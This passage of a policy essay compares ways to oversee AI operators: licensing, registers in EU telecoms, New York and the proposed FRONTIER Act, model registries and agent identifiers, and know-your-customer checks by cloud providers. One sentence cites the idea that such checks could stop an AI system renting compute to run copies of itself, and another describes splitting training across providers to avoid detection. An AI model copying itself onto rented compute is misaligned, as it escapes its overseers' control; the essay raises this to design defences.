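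On 26 June the department allowed some trusted organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable returned the next day. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the government reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but did not define criteria or promise a hearing.

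Other developers could see what might happen to them. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June at the government's request, and received approval for a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the voluntary framework is voluntary only in name. The government completed that framework around the start of August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to learn the framework's text, participants and legal basis. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 30 October officials declared that all 60 pages they had found, including the seven-page framework, were exempt from disclosure.

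The episode supports licensing advocates' claim that withdrawing permission works quickly, even against a very large developer. A fine would have taken years and left the models running in the meantime. But most of the benefits of open licensing were missing. A new developer cannot find out what it has to do to qualify, and a government with a grudge could treat two equally risky models differently without anyone being able to prove it.

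Some of the secrecy is unnecessary. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of compute or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. Published rules may also help a licence requirement withstand a legal challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that anyone required to submit a film for approval must get a prompt decision and quick access to a judge. Courts have not settled how far releasing an AI model counts as speech, but a system with a deadline and a right of appeal would be easier to defend than an open-ended order.

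### Whether licensing is feasible

*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote when GPT-4 was the leading model, argues that malicious developers will not apply for licences. To catch them, the state would have to monitor data centres, and do so more intrusively as training becomes cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in eight or nine years, and too many people could afford it for the state to police them. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that licensing the most powerful models would delay the problem by a few years at most.

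Supporters of licensing can accept much of this. Unlicensed doctors exist too, but the police can act before a patient dies because they only have to show that the doctor has no licence. An open system also gives honest operators less reason to hide than a quota does, because they can get a licence if they meet the conditions. A delay of a few years, or even a month, can help if defenders use it to repair the software that a new model can attack, which is the idea behind the early access in Trump's order. The delay helps much less if a comparable model is already available elsewhere. According to Anthropic, the models that could reproduce Fable's reported findings included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the Commerce Department's letter did not cover.

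Kapoor and Narayanan mainly criticize licensing as a form of non-proliferation, in which only a few companies may build advanced models. Their objection that this would entrench those companies is much weaker against a system without a quota. They also prefer to have academics, companies and non-profit groups develop and evaluate advanced models, and such a system could license all of them.

A more difficult objection to open licensing comes from *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are feasible. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, licensing needs a dedicated agency and clear standards for judging a system before it reaches the market, which would take months or years to establish. Licensing could also burden poorly funded operators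 most, hold back useful safety research and leave the market to a few rich companies. This can happen without a quota. If an application costs $5 million to prepare, the expense can exclude nearly every small developer, even when the criteria are public and the same for everyone.

The usual reply is to license only the most dangerous activities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license models above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models or use AI in high-risk situations. Under such a threshold, the agency would have perhaps a few dozen applicants at first, and the clinic with its chatbot would need no licence unless medical advice counted as high-risk. The FDA's experience after 2012 suggests that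 fees and deadlines can deal with a shortage of staff. Guha and colleagues also find many of the same problems with registration, disclosure and auditing, so their objections alone are not a reason to prefer any of these to licensing.

The lack of reliable tests is harder to fix with money. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the American and British governments and outside groups, for thousands of hours in total, but three days after the release the Commerce Department found the risk unacceptable. Either the tests had missed something serious or the department overreacted, and without an agreed standard it is hard to tell which. A licence granted before release therefore cannot settle whether a model is safe enough, and accountability has to depend heavily on the power to suspend the licence afterwards.

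Anthropic is drafting a standard for the severity of techniques that bypass safeguards, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and hopes it will become the basis for industry-wide rules. These companies know the subject well and have invited others to join, but they would also be writing the conditions that their future competitors have to meet. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, which opposes both the June order and a licensing agency modelled on the FDA, suggests that Anthropic may see the episode as a partial victory because it set a precedent for requiring licences. Anthropic favours a power to block unsafe models, provided that a law sets out a transparent and fair process for using it. An authority could reduce the conflict of interest by giving small developers a say in the criteria and by paying for the required tests, so that a developer without a large safety department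 could still pass them.

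## The case for registering operators without approving them

If tests before release cannot settle whether a model is safe, and an authority has to rely on stopping operators afterwards, it may not need to approve them in advance. It mainly needs to know who the operators are, who owns them and where to send an order. Supporters of registration would let any operator start immediately if it gives the authority these details and follows rules that apply to everyone. Operators would not have to queue for approval, and officials could not use approval decisions to favour established companies. The staff who would have read applications could investigate complaints instead.

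Registration is a serious alternative to licensing for harms that an authority can still limit once they have begun, such as a chatbot recommending wrong doses or a hiring system unfairly rejecting applicants. It cannot replace licensing for irreversible harms, because a developer could register and publish the parameters of a dangerous model the next day.

### General authorisation in European telecoms

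In the late 1990s, a telecoms company often needed an individual licence in each European country. Germany charged one newcomer, i-21, about €5.4 million for its licence, to cover the regulator's expected costs for the next thirty years. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2006 that European law did not allow such a fee. By then, a 2002 directive had replaced most individual licences in the EU with general authorisation. *Directive (EU) 2018/1972*, the EU's current telecoms code, keeps that system.

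Under the code, a government can require a company to notify the regulator but cannot make it wait for a decision. The company may start as soon as it has sent the notification. Governments may ask only for the company's name, legal form and registration number, its address and website, a contact person, a short description of the service, the countries concerned and an expected starting date. If the company needs proof of its status, the regulator has a week to issue a standard declaration, which can be an automatic reply. National regulators forward the notifications to their joint European body, BEREC, which keeps an EU-wide database.

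Certain conditions then apply automatically. Depending on the service, the company may have to protect customers' personal data, secure its network, let police lawfully intercept calls and carry public warnings during disasters. The code lists every permissible condition, so a government cannot invent a new one for an operator it dislikes. Operators also gain rights, including the right to negotiate a connection to other networks, which AT&T's early rivals often lacked. These rights give small companies a reason to register. The AI registers proposed so far offer operators no comparable rights.

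An operator can still lose its right to operate, even though it has no licence to withdraw. The regulator must tell the operator what it has done wrong and hear its side, and can then order it to comply or fine it. If that fails after serious or repeated breaches, the regulator can ban the operator from providing the service. When there is an immediate and serious threat to public safety, the regulator can impose interim measures at once for up to three months, and extend them for another three.

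The United States gives domestic telephone carriers a similar automatic right. In October 2021 the FCC revoked that right, along with permission to carry international calls, for China Telecom's American subsidiary on national security grounds. It gave the company 60 days to stop providing these services. Government agencies had recommended this about eighteen months earlier. A regulator can therefore end an automatic right much as it can revoke a licence, but a careful procedure takes far longer than the Commerce Department took with Fable 5.

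It is hard to tell how much general authorisation did for competition. The EU had opened its telecoms markets several years earlier, in 1998, and it also made former monopolies rent their lines to newcomers, which probably mattered more. But Europe certainly has many operators. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness counted 34 groups with their own mobile networks in the EU and 351 virtual operators, which sell mobile service over somebody else's network. The United States had 3 network groups and 70 virtual operators. Draghi thought Europe had too many network operators for each to invest enough.

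The difference between 34 and 351 is relevant to AI. A virtual operator needs little more than a notification and a contract with a network. A network operator also needs masts and the right to use radio frequencies. Governments still assign those frequencies individually because they are scarce, and most EU countries have only three or four mobile networks. AI could easily develop in the same way, with thousands of registered services that all rent their models from a few developers. Registration would neither cause nor fix that concentration.

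The telecoms register also has a large gap, because the code exempts messaging services such as WhatsApp that do not connect to ordinary telephone numbers. A village internet provider may therefore have to notify the regulator while a service with hundreds of millions of users does not.

### The proposed single passport

A telecoms company that wants to serve the whole EU still has to comply with 27 national frameworks, according to the International Bar Association's *Digital Networks Act*. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a "single passport", under which a company would notify one national regulator and could then operate in every member state its notification covers. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU both have to approve the proposal, and most of it would apply six months after it enters into force, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Digital Networks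 Act* (2026).

Entry would become easier, but it is less clear who would handle breaches. According to DIGITALEUROPE's *Delivering EU scale in connectivity* (2026), a paper from a trade association that wants fewer national procedures, the regulator that receives the notification would lead enforcement of the conditions. JD Supra's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for a Regulation for the Digital Networks Act* stresses that companies would remain subject to national enforcement in every country where they operate. If the lead regulator's decisions matter most, companies have a reason to notify in the country with the most lenient regulator. The EU has had this problem with data protection, where the Irish regulator leads on many large American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Other regulators have complained for years that it is slow.

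BEREC's *The General Authorisation regime in the DNA* (2026) raises a more basic problem: the proposal extends notification to a category of network provider that it does not define. An authority can hardly blame companies for failing to register if they cannot tell whether they have to. An AI register would have the same problem with a term such as "AI service", which could cover anything from a chatbot to a spam filter.

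### New York's register of large developers

New York will start registering AI developers on 1 January 2027. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The section gives the regulator no grounds to refuse a complete statement, so it requires registration rather than a licence.

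The developer must file a statement giving every name under which it does business, the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices, and three contacts. A private company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if a frontier model changes owners or the information changes materially. The regulator publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. It is unclear whether the list will show their owners.

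For listed companies the ownership threshold is 50%, which few shareholders reach. The section also does not specify whether an "interest" in a company means shares or votes, so it is unclear whether Mark Zuckerberg, who owns about 13% of Meta's shares but controls most of its votes, would meet the threshold. These gaps do little harm, because American securities law already requires shareholders with more than 5% of a listed company to disclose their holdings. The rule adds the most information about private companies, whose owners are harder to discover.

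New York's RAISE Act counts a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's AI law uses the same threshold but, unlike New York's, has no register.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a similar national register. It has three tiers, and a developer in a higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below. The bill measures revenue and spending over the previous three years, including those of affiliates.

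| Tier | Which developers | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Those that also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; register |
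| Very large frontier developer | Those that also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Have a government-licensed organisation continuously assess their safeguards |

The registration form is almost the same as New York's, including the rules on owners, but developers would renew their registration every year. The bill requires licences only for the organisations that assess the largest developers, and a developer needs no permission to release a model.

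The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, in which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. The bill would thus let developers enter the market without approval while allowing the government to intervene quickly, although the government cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

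The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is a weakness because training methods keep improving. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take an eighth of that in three years. The model would be just as dangerous, but its developer would no longer have to report it or register. Congress would have to pass another law to cover such models again.

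*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill does to set up the office that would run the register. The bill creates the new post of Under Secretary for AI Security within a definition, but the Under Secretary would have to write the rules for safety frameworks, license the assessors and handle incident reports, among other tasks. The bill does make large developers pay for the register itself.

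Six members of Congress, three from each party, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day, with no further action by early September. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's register opens. If passed, it would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models. Trahan's summary lists New York's law among those the bill would override, so the federal register would probably replace the state's.

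### Registration under the EU's AI Act

The EU registers both models and uses. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model, or of learning that it will. This threshold is a tenth of the American one. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission publishes a list of the models it considers to pose such a risk. These duties have applied since August 2025.

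The Act provides for a public database of systems whose uses it treats as high-risk, including many systems for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. A company of any size that puts such a system on the market has to enter its name, its contact details and the system's purpose. A two-person firm that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore has to register, although it is far below the thresholds in New York or in the FRONTIER Act. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so the database will be of little use before then.

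Companies can decide for themselves that a system is not high-risk, for instance because it only puts documents in order. In 2025 the Commission proposed that they should no longer have to register such systems, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on keeping the requirement. Without it, a regulator that wanted to check whether companies were wrongly exempting themselves would not know which systems to examine.

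The database still omits most operators. A private employer that uses a registered hiring tool does not have to appear in it, though a public authority does. The clinic's chatbot would probably not appear either. If it counted as a medical device, it would belong in a separate EU database.

### Registering models and identifying agents

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers give the government confidential information about each large model, including how they trained it and what it can do. They wanted governments to understand the industry better before deciding how else to regulate it. McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and colleagues developed the idea in *AI Model Registries* (2024). They would enforce registration mainly by barring other businesses from using unregistered models,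 with fines as a backup.

This makes customers do part of the authority's work. The clinic's host would have to look up a model before running it, and a developer that did not register would lose its business customers even in a country where the authority could not collect a fine. The method works less well for open-weight models, because someone who runs a downloaded copy at home has no business customers who would check. It is also unclear when an altered copy becomes a new model. If every alteration counts, the registry fills with near-duplicates, and Hugging Face already had hundreds of thousands of models. If small alterations do not count, a copy with its safeguards removed can pass as the registered original.

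Alan Chan, Noam Kolt, Peter Wills and colleagues go further in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), proposing identifiers for individual running copies of a system, even for a single chat session. Each identifier would come with information about the system and whom to contact if it malfunctions. The researchers consider this most useful for systems that make payments or contact people, such as agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

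Suppose the clinic has an agent that orders medicines, and it orders ten thousand boxes of a blood thinner. If the agent has an identifier, the wholesaler can find out which clinic runs it and phone the clinic before shipping. To prevent forgery, the issuer could sign the identifier digitally with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. The wholesaler could refuse orders from agents without a valid identifier. No authority would need a complete list of operators in advance, since each operator would have to identify itself when its agent tried to do something important.

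Websites have long used a similar system, in which certificates let a browser check that it has reached the site whose address the user typed. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and created false ones, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and it went bankrupt within weeks. This penalty was harsher and quicker than most regulators could have imposed. But only a few companies make popular browsers, so they largely decide whose certificates are of any use. Large websites and payment companies could gain the same power over AI agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an earlier paper by Chan and colleagues, discusses the risk that such measures will concentrate power.

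Certificates also show how price affects what an identifier can prove. They became much more common after the non-profit Let's Encrypt started issuing them automatically and for free in 2015. Its certificates confirm that the applicant controls a web address, but not who the applicant is. If agent identifiers were equally cheap, an investigator might be able to trace one only as far as an email account.

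### Registers that list only well-known companies

A register of large developers spares small ones the paperwork, so it can hardly push them out of the market. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* describes the bill's requirements as varying with the size of the developer, and Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the focus on the largest developers as a way to protect innovation. Any regulator could already name those companies, so the register would not reveal unknown operators. It would still be useful because it would give the regulator a contact who has to answer, a formal statement of who owns each private developer, and a clear breach to act on if a developer does not file.

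The ownership rules in particular apply where they are needed least. The shell company that sells a companion chatbot and hides its owner would not have to register in New York or under the FRONTIER Act, because it has trained no large model. It most likely would not have to register in the EU's database either, because companionship is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses.

Even a very advanced developer could stay off both American registers if it had too little revenue, as would a company that spends $5 billion on training but sells nothing. Such a company would still have to report serious incidents, and to publish a report if it released a frontier model, but it would not have to disclose its owners. The registers also leave out companies that only host models. Both definitions of a frontier developer depend on who trained the model, so they exclude a company that runs somebody else's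 open-weight model for a million users.

Telecoms law has a better way of sparing small companies, which is to let governments exempt them from the fees while keeping them on the list. If 20,000 AI operators each spent an hour on a form like the European telecoms notification, the total would be about twelve working years, but the burden on each operator would be small, and the fees matter more. If the register and its staff cost $5 million a year, an equal share would be $250 per operator, but most would pay nothing if the largest companies covered the cost.

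The form would need a question about beneficial owners, which is not in the European telecoms notification. An honest clinic could answer it in a minute, but the owner of the shell company would have strong reason to lie or not file. The authority would therefore need information from someone else who deals with the company, such as the supplier that rents it compute.

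## The case for identity checks by compute providers

An AI operator can leave its owner off a form, but it needs computers to run a service, and most operators rent theirs. Advocates of a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for compute want to require the companies that rent out computers to identify their customers. There could then be any number of operators, because the authority would supervise only the cloud companies' checks. If 20,000 operators rented from 25 cloud companies, it would have 25 sets of checks to supervise. The cloud companies, which already have a contract with every customer and a way to bill it, would carry out the checks.

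A cloud company can also cut off a customer's access, which the keeper of a register cannot do. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) contrasts this with selling chips. A government cannot get back an exported chip or control what the buyer does with it, whereas a provider can limit or end access to rented compute at any time.

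### How a check would work

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim modelled their scheme on the checks that banks make to prevent money laundering. Microsoft had already proposed something similar. Heim, Egan and colleagues developed the idea in a 2024 paper, *Governing Through the Cloud*, which gives compute providers four roles: keeping AI systems secure, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules against them.

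If an unknown company asked a cloud provider for 20,000 AI chips for five months, the provider would, under Egan and Heim's scheme, ask for proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors. It would also ask for the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and official identity number of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would check the answers against government registers. The company should already have most of this information, because its bank will have asked for it too.

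Next, the provider checks whether the company or its owners appear on official lists, including the American sanctions list and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. The provider also asks what the compute is for, in general terms, and whether the company will sublet any of it. Money from an unclear source and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need are both warning signs.

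The provider continues to monitor usage after the customer starts renting compute. If the customer said it would run a chatbot but its usage looks like training a new model, the provider asks for an explanation. It reports customers that fit the government's high-risk profile and refuses service when the rules require it. It also records what it supplied or refused, so that investigators can later reconstruct what happened. Egan and Heim add that checking for a real legal entity behind each account could stop an AI system from renting compute on its own, for instance to run copies of itself.

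If five people each own 20% of the company, none of them meets the 25% shareholding threshold for beneficial ownership, and the provider has to judge whether any of them has substantial control. New York's register of large developers, with its 5% threshold for private companies, would list all five.

### What a cloud company can see

Egan and Heim would apply the full procedure only to customers above a certain amount of compute, measured in operations. Providers can work this out from their bills, because they charge for AI chips by the hour. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is about 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's widely used H100, a training run at the American frontier threshold takes

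10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

Renting 20,000 chips for about 145 days would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip per hour. Only a large provider could fill an order that size, and it would almost certainly notice.

| Use of compute | Operations | Chip-hours | For example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training at the American frontier threshold | 10²⁶ | 69 million | 20,000 chips for 145 days |
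| Training at the EU's threshold | 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 2,000 chips for 145 days |
| Running a downloaded model on one server | at most 10²³ a year | 70,000 a year | 8 chips all year |

The server in the last row would need about a thousand years to reach 10²⁶ operations. It might run a companion chatbot with thousands of users, but to the provider it would look much like a server that renders animated films. If the operator keeps the server in its own office, no provider sees it.

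A large training run is also harder to detect if the developer spreads it over many sites. If ten providers each supply 2,000 chips, each counts only a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations. Bank customers have long split large cash deposits to avoid scrutiny in the same way. Training across distant sites is less efficient because they have to exchange updates over slower connections, but researchers keep finding ways to exchange less data. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information about their customers, but warn that American antitrust law may restrict this. The providers could instead report their larger customers to the authority, which would add up the chip-hours. Either way, someone has to know who owns each customer, because ten companies with one hidden owner would otherwise look like ten small developers.

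Some of the largest developers, such as Google and Meta, train models in their own data centres and so have no outside provider to check them. Their identities are known, but the authority would have to rely on their own reports of how much compute a model took. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might have to keep the same records about themselves.

### The American proposal of January 2024

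The US government came close to adopting a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud providers. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, proposed *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The regulation would have applied to every American company that rents out computing infrastructure, even for a free trial. It combined Joe Biden's AI order of October 2023 with an order Donald Trump signed in January 2021, which was aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them for an attack and move on before investigators arrive.

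Each provider would have had to collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and internet addresses, and the same details for the beneficial owners of a company. It would have had to verify these identities only for foreigners. Providers could have chosen their own methods, as long as they led to a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would also have had to decide when to refuse or close an account after a failed check, and how to help honest customers who were wrongly rejected. They would have had to keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used, and tell the department each year how often they had been unable to verify a foreign customer.

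Checking only foreigners is a weakness, because a foreigner who passes for an American escapes verification. The department asked for comments on whether the data would be enough to tell foreigners from Americans. An American could also easily have stayed hidden behind a shell company, since the provider would have asked who owned the company but would not have had to check the answer.

The proposal dealt more firmly with resellers, which rent compute in bulk and sell it on. American resellers would have had the same duties as other providers. Foreign resellers would have needed an identification programme that met the same standards. If evidence showed that a foreign reseller had no such programme or did not apply it, the American provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies would have been exempt.

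Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer that used their compute to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and to pass on similar reports from foreign resellers. These were the first rules proposed under Biden's AI order, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* (2024). The Commerce Department would have decided later which models counted, but the order used 10²⁶ operations as a provisional threshold. The Secretary of Commerce could also have restricted or banned accounts for a particular foreign customer, or for customers from a whole country, if hackers there often used American servers.

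The department took comments until 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) providers* lists no later event in its timeline, and no final rule appears to have followed. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training. The identity checks rest on Trump's own order, so his administration could still adopt them.

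In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough compute to train a frontier model, whatever the customer's nationality. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

### American rules in December 2026

The American rules that now make cloud companies check their customers are export controls aimed mainly at China. For years these controls covered selling chips but not renting them out. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to official opinions from 2009 and 2014, which held that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

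In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to sell China some chips, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, but attached a know-your-customer (KYC) condition. According to the Federal Register (2026), the exporter must submit a description of how the buyer checks who uses the chips remotely. It must also list intended remote users that are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or any of five other places. A Chinese cloud company thus has to explain its identity checks to the American government, which may struggle to confirm that the company carries them out.

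The department has wavered on broader controls. In March it withdrew a draft rule that would have required its approval for exports of advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026). On 19 November it brought a narrower rule into force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

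The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide significant computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed, and that data centres operating as a single unit count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that qualifies for an exclusion.

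An H200 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit is roughly 760 chips. At the rate used earlier, 760 chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, in one year, but would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The rule therefore covers customers well below the frontier.

The rule also requires "robust due diligence on their customers", including direct and indirect owners, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). A data centre in Singapore that wants more American chips now has a strong reason to find out who owns a customer, but it mainly has to check whether the customer belongs to a Chinese group. A reckless developer from Canada could rent 20,000 chips without raising any question under this rule.

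In Congress, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced the Cloud Security Act in June. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Voluntary reporting is much weaker than a duty to report, because a provider loses money if it reports a profitable customer. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes growing support in both parties for tighter controls on chips. No American rule yet appears to require cloud companies in general to verify their customers' identities or report large training runs.

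### Cloud companies that compete with their customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to AI developers and also sell their own AI models. Anthropic, which now supplies cloud infrastructure too, has the same conflict of interest. Under a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, a small developer might have to tell a competitor who owns it, where its money comes from and what it wants to train.

The competitor would know some of this anyway, since a customer cannot hide an order for 20,000 chips from its supplier. The greater danger is that the provider could use the checks as an official-sounding reason to delay or refuse service. A developer that loses five months because its documents "need further review" may never find out whether the provider was being careful or protecting its own model.

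The Fable 5 episode began with a report by Amazon's researchers and showed how much a supplier's findings can matter. Amazon supplies Anthropic with compute and sells competing models, but it is also a large investor in Anthropic, so it had reasons both to report the problem and to keep quiet. Most small developers have no such tie to the company that would check them.

A regulator could remove much of the conflict by having an independent firm check the documents and tell the provider only whether the customer passed. The provider would still count chip-hours, as it already does for billing. If it refused a customer that had passed, it would have to give written reasons within a few days, and the customer could appeal to the authority. European telecoms operators have a similar protection, the right to negotiate a connection to a competitor's network. Without such protection, a KYC rule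 could become a licensing system run by three companies with two-thirds of the market.

The rule can work with many suppliers. The department estimated that its 2024 proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, and thousands of American banks check their customers' identities. If a developer splits its work among many suppliers, an authority that collects the reports can still notice, although this is easier when there are few suppliers.

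### What the checks would cost

Identity checks could still put small cloud providers at a disadvantage. The estimate of 1,837 adds every American reseller of telecoms services to a core group of 25 cloud providers. Most of these resellers probably sell no compute, but 99% of them have 500 employees or fewer, so those that do are likely to be small. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have let American resellers use the identification programme of the provider whose compute they resell. It also dropped the idea of checking national identity numbers because it considered this too burdensome.

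The cost of identity checks matters most for small orders. If verifying a company and its owners costs $200, that is trivial for a $140 million training run but ten times the $20 a student would pay to rent one chip for ten hours at $2 an hour. A provider required to run the full check would probably turn the student away, as some banks have done with small customers they consider risky. Egan and Heim avoid this problem by setting a high threshold, which they expected to cover only a handful of models at first. Microsoft, Google and the other companies that rent out compute on this scale could easily afford the checks. Microsoft's support for KYC may be sincere, but a strict rule without a threshold would also suit a company that can spread the cost over millions of accounts.

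### Customers' secrets

Egan and Heim argue that a compute provider does not need to see a customer's data or code. Developers guard both closely, and some clouds sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to look at what the customer is doing. But the provider still knows how many chips the customer ordered, of what type and how they are connected, and training a large model usually requires a different arrangement from running one. This is enough to notice a very large project, but not to tell whether it is dangerous or even to confirm that the customer has described it truthfully.

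Storing customers' identity records creates a separate risk of theft. The 2024 proposal would have left providers holding payment details and internet addresses for millions of people and companies. If an independent firm did the checks, fewer places would hold these records, but a break-in at that firm would expose customers of many cloud providers at once.

### Customers that go abroad

A customer that wants to avoid identity checks can rent from a provider in a country that doesn't require them. Companies that commented on an early version of the American plan warned that the power to block foreign accounts would drive business to foreign clouds. Egan and Heim argue that banning Chinese customers from American clouds altogether would cost American companies sales, push China to build its own alternatives and leave the American government knowing less about what Chinese developers do. They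 instead recommend identity checks with narrower restrictions, and international standards so that customers gain less by moving.

The November rule is a more forceful answer because its conditions apply wherever the chips go. A data centre in Brazil that needs American chips has to meet American conditions, whatever Brazilian law requires. This works because Nvidia, an American firm, supplies most AI accelerators. The rule therefore relies on concentration in the chip market rather than in the market for AI services. It would be weaker if Chinese manufacturers started selling comparable chips widely, although that would be good for competition.

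### Operators below the threshold

Compute thresholds are a good way to find developers that train very large models from scratch. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some much smaller, specialised models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and they leave those to other safeguards. A developer can also adapt a powerful open-weight model with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. As training methods improve, dangerous models will need less compute, and more of them will fall below any fixed threshold, including the FRONTIER Act's. Egan and Heim propose that the government and industry review the threshold regularly. But each time the threshold is lowered, the checks cover more customers who are doing nothing dangerous and become more expensive.

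The shell company with the companion chatbot is far below any such threshold. For the authority to find its owner, providers would need to run a simpler check on every business customer, covering only who owns the company and whether the documents are genuine. Customers who rent a chip for an afternoon could be exempt. At $200 per company, checking 20,000 operators would cost $4 million, less than 3% of the bill for one frontier training run.

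Even then, the cloud company might not know that the shell company exists. Many service providers pay a host for each answer from a model the host runs, so they never rent chips themselves. The 2024 proposal probably did not cover such hosts, since it defined infrastructure as computing on which customers can run software of their choice. An AI rule could extend the duty to hosts, so that the cloud company identifies the host and the host identifies the shell company. But if the shell company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a server it has bought, neither check would identify it.

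## The case for many hosts running a model under common rules

In federated deployment, a developer supplies its model only under contract, so it knows who every host is, even one that runs the model on a server in its own office. The developer can also make all the hosts follow the same rules, however many there are. Its supporters argue that a market could then have thousands of hosts, while an authority would deal mainly with whoever sets the rules. Clinics could keep patients' data on site, and if one host failed, its customers could move to another with the same model.

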